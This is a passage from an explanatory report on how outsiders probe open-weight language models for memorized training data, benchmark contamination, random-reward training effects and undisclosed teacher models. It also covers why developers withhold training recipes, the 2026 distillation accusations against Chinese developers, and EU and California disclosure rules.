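and a common rule counts a text as memorized if the similarity is above 0.9. By this rule, OLMo 2 reproduced almost nothing in 100,000 attempts. Barbero and colleagues then compared the texts' embeddings, which depend more on meaning than on exact wording, and set the threshold at 0.95. They estimate that character matching had missed at least nine-tenths of what the model reproduced.

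In one example, the model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$. The training data contain the same question with the same correct option, 5184, but mostly different wrong options. The two texts score only 0.70 on character similarity but 0.99 on embedding similarity. Both write $6^4$ as "64" in the explanation. This shared mistake is good evidence that the model reproduced the training example rather than inventing a similar one.

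Embedding matches are also easier to get by accident. When Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only a generic start-of-text token, its output still had an average similarity of 0.857 to the closest SFT example, compared with 0.892 when they added the conversation tokens. They chose the 0.95 threshold by reading samples. A common type of exercise may have a close match among 939,000 examples even if the model never trained on them. Running the same test on a model trained on other data would show how often this happens.

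Barbero and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples. It scored 78.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73.8 for a rerun on the original data, but 50.3 on IFEval, compared with 66.2. The generated data were a useful substitute for much of the original dataset. But training on a model's output is also distillation, which can work even if none of the output matches the original examples.

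The method also recovered some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's reinforcement-learning training questions word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the response and does not directly make the question more likely. The probability of some training questions still rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Barbero and colleagues don't know what caused the increase. Part of it may come from the model becoming more likely to produce this style of question in general, which researchers could check by measuring the probability of similar questions that were not in the training data.

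When a developer withholds its training data, outsiders can get the model to generate possible examples but can't confirm that they were in the data. Barbero and colleagues got Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to write a question about a Python error and a mathematics problem with the reasoning written out, and they say only that these resemble possible training examples. Such output may suggest what kinds of data Alibaba used, but it can't establish the dataset's size, its mixture or who wrote the responses.

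### Test questions in Qwen2.5

Outsiders can test for benchmark questions more reliably, because the questions are public. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
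| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialized mathematics model, correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when 40% of each problem was cut off, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can't normally solve a problem with that much missing.

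Qwen completed none of the problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, both released after Qwen2.5. If it were simply better than Llama at predicting mathematical text, it should have completed some of them. This makes memorization by far the best explanation for the MATH-500 result. A benchmark's age alone doesn't determine whether it has leaked, though, since Qwen completed almost none of MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

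The test doesn't show how the problems got into the training data. Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub and other sites host benchmark problems with their solutions, so Alibaba may have collected them unintentionally. The filter Alibaba describes for Qwen2.5 should have removed exact copies of all but the shortest problems, but the completion rates suggest that it missed many.

### Gains from random rewards

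Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. The model started at 49.4 on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
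| Nothing in particular (a 50% chance for every response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 mostly improved little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions Qwen2.5-Math could not have memorized, the weaker rewards changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so if most of the answers rewarded at random are right, most of the penalized ones are too, and the effects should cancel out. Rewarding mostly right answers therefore probably doesn't explain why random rewards work.

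Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points.

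They suggest that GRPO's clipping strengthens such habits. When a token's probability rises past the upper limit, further rewards have no effect but penalties still do, so random rewards tend to push the probability back down. Below the lower limit, only rewards have an effect, so they tend to push it up. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token starts at a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both corrections can occur. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is

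$$0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$$

which no probability can reach. Only the upward correction remains, so tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, scores rose or fell by chance. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the main explanation.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to contamination. They generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This supports their explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with high-precision decimals, where writing code without running it may help less. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorization.

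Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well, and calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to guide learning. They argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. One co-author works at Alibaba, which has an interest in whether people attribute the gains to contamination.

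The starting score may also exaggerate the effect. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Some of the 21.4 points may therefore come from the model overcoming a poorly suited prompt.

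The most informative follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses OLMo 2 because Ai2 published checkpoints from throughout its training. It tested correct and random rewards on these checkpoints with newly generated arithmetic problems. Neither kind of reward helped much early in pretraining, but correct rewards began to work later. Random rewards produced large gains only after the model entered mid-training, the last phase before post-training, when Ai2 switched to a curated mixture with more task-focused data.

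Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining phase, and the other had gone through 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, an increase of about 0.1%. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both checkpoints were trained on the same right and wrong answers.

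Because the problems were new, the model can't have memorized them, although the mid-training data may have contained similar ones. Results also varied greatly between runs. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but by only 4.5 points on average. A team that tried random rewards once could easily reach the wrong conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause of the gains as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

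### Why the base model matters

Undisclosed base training makes claims about post-training hard to assess. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by almost 22 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by only 7.7 points more. A new reward that raises the score by 22 points is therefore barely better than a random one. The paper recommends that researchers include random rewards as a control and test new methods on several families of models.

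If a model has memorized test answers through contamination, its score overstates how well it will solve new problems. If training instead increases how often the model uses a good strategy it already had, the improvement may be real, but the recipe may not work on a base model that lacks the strategy.

Base models with the same test score can respond very differently to the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on their arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Researchers can investigate such differences in OLMo 2 because Ai2 published its training data, but Alibaba hasn't released the data for Qwen2.5's base models.

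This also affects the R1 replications *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B and relied heavily on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues found signs that smaller Qwen2.5 models had memorized parts of that test. Contamination is a less likely explanation for *DAPO*'s rise from 30 to 50, because the models with those scores started from the same weights. But some of the 50 may come from test problems in Qwen's training data.

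### Looking for an undisclosed teacher

A model calling itself ChatGPT is only weak evidence that it was distilled from ChatGPT, meaning trained on ChatGPT's responses. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model can learn to give that name from pretraining. If, for example, 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes used its name, and so did 40% of models that only saw it on the web, a model's use of the name would raise the odds that it was distilled by a factor of only 1.5. A model that never uses another model's name may still have been distilled, since Meta and Google remove such mistakes from their training data.

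*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students copied their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of adjectives and nouns. These patterns were better clues to a teacher's identity than shared phrases, which were unreliable on their own. The paper's method chooses from a list of candidates, so it can mislead if the real teacher isn't on the list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's.

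Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the model with an earlier version of itself. For a text $y$ written by a possible teacher, they calculate

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the average loss per token of the model under investigation and $\ell_R$ is that of the earlier version. A high score means that the text became much more predictable between the two versions.

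Suppose teacher A's answer to the train question has a loss of 1.3 under the earlier version and 0.8 under the later one, while teacher B's answer has losses of 0.7 and 0.6. The loss fell by 0.5 for A's answer and by 0.1 for B's, which points to A. B's answer has the lower loss under the later version, but perhaps only because B writes simple sentences.

Rawat and colleagues tested this method on 19 small models they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. It identified every teacher correctly, and in one test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have been trained on R1's responses.

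The method is less reliable for detecting whether distillation happened at all. Its accuracy was 83% with a detection threshold set using other students of the same teachers, but 61% when the teacher was new. It also failed completely to identify R1 as the teacher from R1's final answers without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because users of some closed reasoning models see only an answer or a summary of the reasoning.

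Rawat and colleagues also examined three models with disputed or undisclosed origins, though they stress that these results are preliminary. The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had moved much closer to R1 than to any other candidate since its preview version of November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March, so Alibaba could have trained it on R1's responses. If it did, R1 also influenced Qwen3 indirectly, because QwQ-32B wrote Qwen3's first reasoning examples.

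The evidence about R1 itself is weaker. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top as possible teachers, but the test compared R1 with a much smaller earlier DeepSeek model, which had 16 billion parameters. Many changes between the two could have made o1's text more predictable to R1. A second test used o1's tendency to write unusual characters. R1 scored about 13 times as high as any model the researchers had deliberately distilled from o1, which suggests that the test also picked up other differences. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It says OpenAI's answers were already on the web, which could explain some of the similarity.

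Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss because OpenAI never released the base version, so they used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but the researchers call any conclusion highly uncertain. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

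## Why developers release weights and keep recipes

Outsiders search the weights for signs of teacher models and leaked test questions because developers leave these out of their reports, usually without explaining why. OpenAI did give reasons in its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models for omitting the training method, the dataset and the model's size. But GPT-4 was a closed model, while a developer that releases weights has already given competitors a working copy of its model, so it must have some further reason for withholding the recipe. Some of the proposed reasons rest on company statements or legal documents, but many are inferred from what companies publish and omit.

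### Selling a model that anyone can download

Releasing weights can bring a developer many users. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Many organizations like to run a model on their own servers to keep control of sensitive data, as a Morningstar analyst explains in Antena 3's *CNN*.

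A developer that releases weights can still charge for running the model. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, said that paid access through its own servers is the company's largest source of revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* from 聯合新聞網. He also said that Kimi K3 is too large for most customers to host themselves.

Kimi K3's licence protects this income. The Indian Express reports that a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to language models and earns more than \$20 million a year. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or more than \$20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Lambert lists similar revenue limits in the licences of MiniMax M3 and Meta's open version of Muse Spark. These licences are good evidence that developers want their models to be widely used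 but also want to keep the hosting business.

Meta had a different reason for releasing Llama. In an open letter published with Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing models doesn't undercut Meta's revenue because its business doesn't depend on selling access to them. Lambert describes the general strategy as commoditizing a complement. A complement is a product people use together with yours, and when it gets cheaper, demand for yours tends to rise. Language models complement Meta's apps as petrol complements cars.

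### What competitors could reuse

The competitive argument for keeping the recipe secret is that it stays valuable longer than the weights. A model loses most of its commercial value when a better one comes out, but its developer can reuse the data, rewards and filters. Mistral filtered problems for Ministral 3 with the method it had used for Magistral, and OpenAI used similar reinforcement learning for o3 and gpt-oss. A competitor can run the model or distill from it with only the weights, but with the training tasks and rewards it can also improve its own, possibly stronger, base model.

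The reports show that developers reuse recipes, but readers mostly have to infer why developers withhold them. xAI, which has released the weights of older Grok models, came closer to stating a motive in December 2025, when it sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

Some companies publish a lot and remain competitive. A ByteDance team published *DAPO*'s algorithm and training problems. DeepSeek published most of R1's settings in September 2025, and ten months later it was still among the top five developers on OpenRouter. NVIDIA releases much of its Nemotron data, though it sells the processors other developers need for training and so benefits when they train more models.

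Competition explains why companies withhold carefully assembled data better than it explains why they withhold methods or totals. DeepSeek did not release its questions and responses, which cost more to replace than a learning rate. Amazon published a detailed recipe for Rufus-Air, but it had used SFT data that competitors could already download. Meta has never said how many human comparisons it used for Llama 3, and it's hard to see how that total would help a competitor now that Meta has moved on to Muse models with a different training pipeline.

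### Copyright suits over training data

Developers also risk copyright suits when they name their data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion to settle a class action, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about \$3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, Fortune (2026) reports.

The possible cost of losing such a case is much higher. US law allows a court to award between \$750 and \$30,000 for each work, and up to \$150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 works, the total could range from

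$$500{,}000 \times 750 = 375 \text{ million dollars} \quad \text{to} \quad 500{,}000 \times 150{,}000 = 75 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Naming training datasets can give plaintiffs evidence that a developer used their work. Meta's first LLaMA paper, from February 2023, named Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's Llama 2 report, released later that month, did not name its datasets. Meta had probably written most of the report before the suit, so the suit alone doesn't explain the change.

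The risk of a copyright suit gives developers more reason to withhold details of pretraining than of post-training. In *Bartz*, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the later settlement covered claims about the pirated copies. Developers pay annotators for much of their post-training data and generate much of the rest with their own models, though some comes from existing texts. When post-training Qwen2.5, Alibaba used passages from its pretraining data as responses, so releasing those examples would also have revealed part of the pretraining set. But developers could disclose a learning rate, a reward formula or the order of the training stages without risking a copyright suit.

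### When naming a teacher admits a breach

The owner of a teacher model can restrict the use of its responses by contract, even when copyright does not protect them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. If a developer broke such a rule, an accurate published list of its teacher models would be evidence of the breach.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. It said they had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors using it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the alleged use would have broken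 its regional rules whatever the purpose. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

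Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade responses against a rubric, which made Claude a reward model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few compared with the about 800,000 examples in R1's SFT set, but if most were grades, they could have supplied a large part of a dataset like the one used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. V3 made 264,000 comparisons for the 66,000 pairs DeepSeek kept in that dataset, four for each pair. If Claude supplied such grades, it would have influenced the model without writing any of its training responses, and methods that look for a teacher's wording in the student would probably miss that influence.

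Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, shared payment methods, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its account.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Rumours that Kimi K3 had learned from Claude began soon after its launch in July 2026. On 21 July, Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of another model. He credited a new optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), a way to process long texts with less computation, and a new way to pass information between layers. These changes to the architecture and general training may well account for much of K3's performance, but they don't establish who or what wrote the responses Moonshot used for SFT.

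The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of US models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Another official called it a heist of American intellectual property. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several experts found the accusation political or reckless. They pointed to the lack of evidence and argued that training on a model's outputs isn't theft, because the outputs aren't protected by copyright.

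Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. His reply is convincing against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs, because pretraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes far longer than two weeks. But a developer could collect responses from Fable 5 and fine-tune an existing model on them in that time, and earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

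Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has reason to play down K3, conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3*. He still criticized the release, arguing that open-weight models reduce the returns on developing frontier models. Moonshot's report, published on 27 July, didn't settle the question of distillation because it doesn't say where the SFT responses came from.

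### The September accusations and China's reply

On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distilling US models on an industrial scale. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

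According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), they also said the developers had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams.

Two days later, Anthropic published a 145-page report on misuse of Claude, with much larger figures than in February. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界. DeepSeek's figure is about 80 times its February total. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, who allegedly wanted to improve Qwen.

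Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly sending some Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. In one instance, Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond.

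Anthropic could tell from its records that Moonshot received the answers, but not what Moonshot did with them. A shortage of processors is another possible reason for rerouting requests. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch because demand was close to its capacity, although that came late in the period Anthropic describes. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the accusation, because it competes with these companies and was preparing to go public.

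The agencies made the broadest claim, that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' development "but the critical core of it", as quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Counts of exchanges can't establish this. To measure how much a model gained from Claude's answers, someone would have to train it with and without them.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. It also accused the US of a double standard, because American developers openly distill Chinese models. Ai2, for example, trained Olmo 3 Think on responses from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and Amazon used responses from several Chinese models for Rufus-Air. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows this, whereas Anthropic forbids distilling its models. The disagreement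 is therefore mainly about permission, which the ministry's comparison leaves out.

By September, naming a US teacher model was much riskier for a Chinese developer than it had been a year earlier, because the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. This gives developers a strong motive to leave teacher models out of their reports, though it doesn't show that any particular developer did so for that reason.

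Some open-weight licences also set conditions on using a model's outputs. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, anyone who uses Llama's outputs to train a model and then distributes it must put "Llama" in the new model's name. Lambert observes that such branding rules have largely not stuck.

Contract terms can't explain every unnamed teacher. Google didn't name the teacher it used for Gemma 3, though it was probably one of Google's own models. Meta did name Muse Spark, and Mistral reported an experiment with R1's responses. Developers seem readier to name a teacher when they own it or its licence allows distillation, but they don't always do so.

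### Bought data, misuse and paperwork

Developers may not have the right to release some of their post-training data. Feuer writes that very little high-quality reinforcement-learning data is public, so other new AI companies buy closed datasets from brokers. Suppose a broker plans to sell the same set of agent tasks to five developers for \$1 million each. If the first buyer published the tasks, the broker could lose the other four sales, so it would probably forbid publication in the contract.

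Feuer doesn't name the companies or the brokers, so this is testimony from someone in the field rather than evidence about a particular model. The explanation also has limits. Alibaba and DeepSeek generated much of their SFT data with their own models, so a broker's contract wouldn't stop them from releasing that data. A contract that forbids a developer to release a dataset may still allow it to disclose the dataset's size and purpose.

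The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some safety data, but a weak reason to withhold the rest of a recipe once the weights are public. Anthropic argues that releasing the weights of illicitly distilled models spreads dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If so, the harm comes from the weights, which anyone can use immediately. An attacker would gain little more from other details of the recipe, such as how many mathematics problems the developer used.

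Writing a usable account of post-training also takes work. Marin kept full records of Snowball's many versions as it developed them. A team with poorer records would have to reconstruct and check its model's history afterwards. Companies that make the effort can become much more transparent. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs raised its transparency score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

But it is hard to blame paperwork for what AI21 Labs stopped disclosing. It reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company that already has a way to calculate these figures needs little extra work to update them. Paperwork is an even less likely reason for Alibaba's omission of Qwen3's 3,995 reasoning questions, since Alibaba must already have had them in a file that the training software could read.

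### What the EU requires of open models

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and suggest that governments may need to step in. The EU has done so with its AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed four main duties on developers of general-purpose models:

| Duty | Who can see the result | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
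| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Publication encouraged | No |
| Summary of the training content | Everyone | No |

The exemption removes the duty to write technical documentation, which is the duty that comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a recipe. The documentation has to describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimizes for, and the origin and amount of the data. Even a developer without the exemption gives it only to regulators, so it wouldn't help another team repeat the training.

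To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit the number of users or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses. Kimi K3's licence therefore appears not to qualify, while the Apache 2.0 licence used by Gemma 4 and gpt-oss does.

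The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, a third of the threshold. R1's extra training would not have changed that much. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, well over it. The exemption therefore depends on the amount of computing, and a developer can qualify without disclosing anything about post-training.

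EU lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's preamble that an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data used for training or fine-tuning. They therefore still require open-source developers to publish a summary of their training data.

In July 2025, the Commission published a template for the summary, with a notice explaining that developers must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. But developers report the size of their text data only by choosing one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. As with the Transparency Index's point for data size, DeepSeek's answer would be the same with or without R1's SFT data.

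Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for that type of content. Most post-training datasets are far too small to reach this share. For private datasets bought from other companies, a general description is often enough.

The template requires much more detail about synthetic data. Developers must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated their data, and describe any others that did. Gemma 3's report would not meet this requirement, because it mentions a "large" teacher without naming it. A developer that had secretly trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude, file a false summary or stay out of the EU market. Developers might not have to disclose a teacher that only graded responses, because it wouldn't have generated the training text.

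### California's law and the published summaries

California's AB 2013, the law that xAI challenged, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022, with no exemption for open-source models. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether they contain copyrighted, purchased or personal data.

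AB 2013 defines training to include fine-tuning, so it covers post-training data too. But developers only have to disclose whether they used synthetic data, not which model produced it. A developer could therefore comply without identifying a teacher model it would have to name in the EU. Neither law requires developers to publish their rewards, settings or the data itself.

Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher in the 2025 Transparency Index, but Wan and colleagues found that most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies rather than training. The index came out before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking the rules. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, such as R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but this delay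 doesn't apply to later models such as Gemma 4 and Kimi K3.

Hugging Face has published an EU summary for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus have published one too. Both teams had already disclosed far more about their training than the EU template requires. For example, Hugging Face had reported that some of SmolLM3's reasoning examples were generated with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a use that Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence allows.
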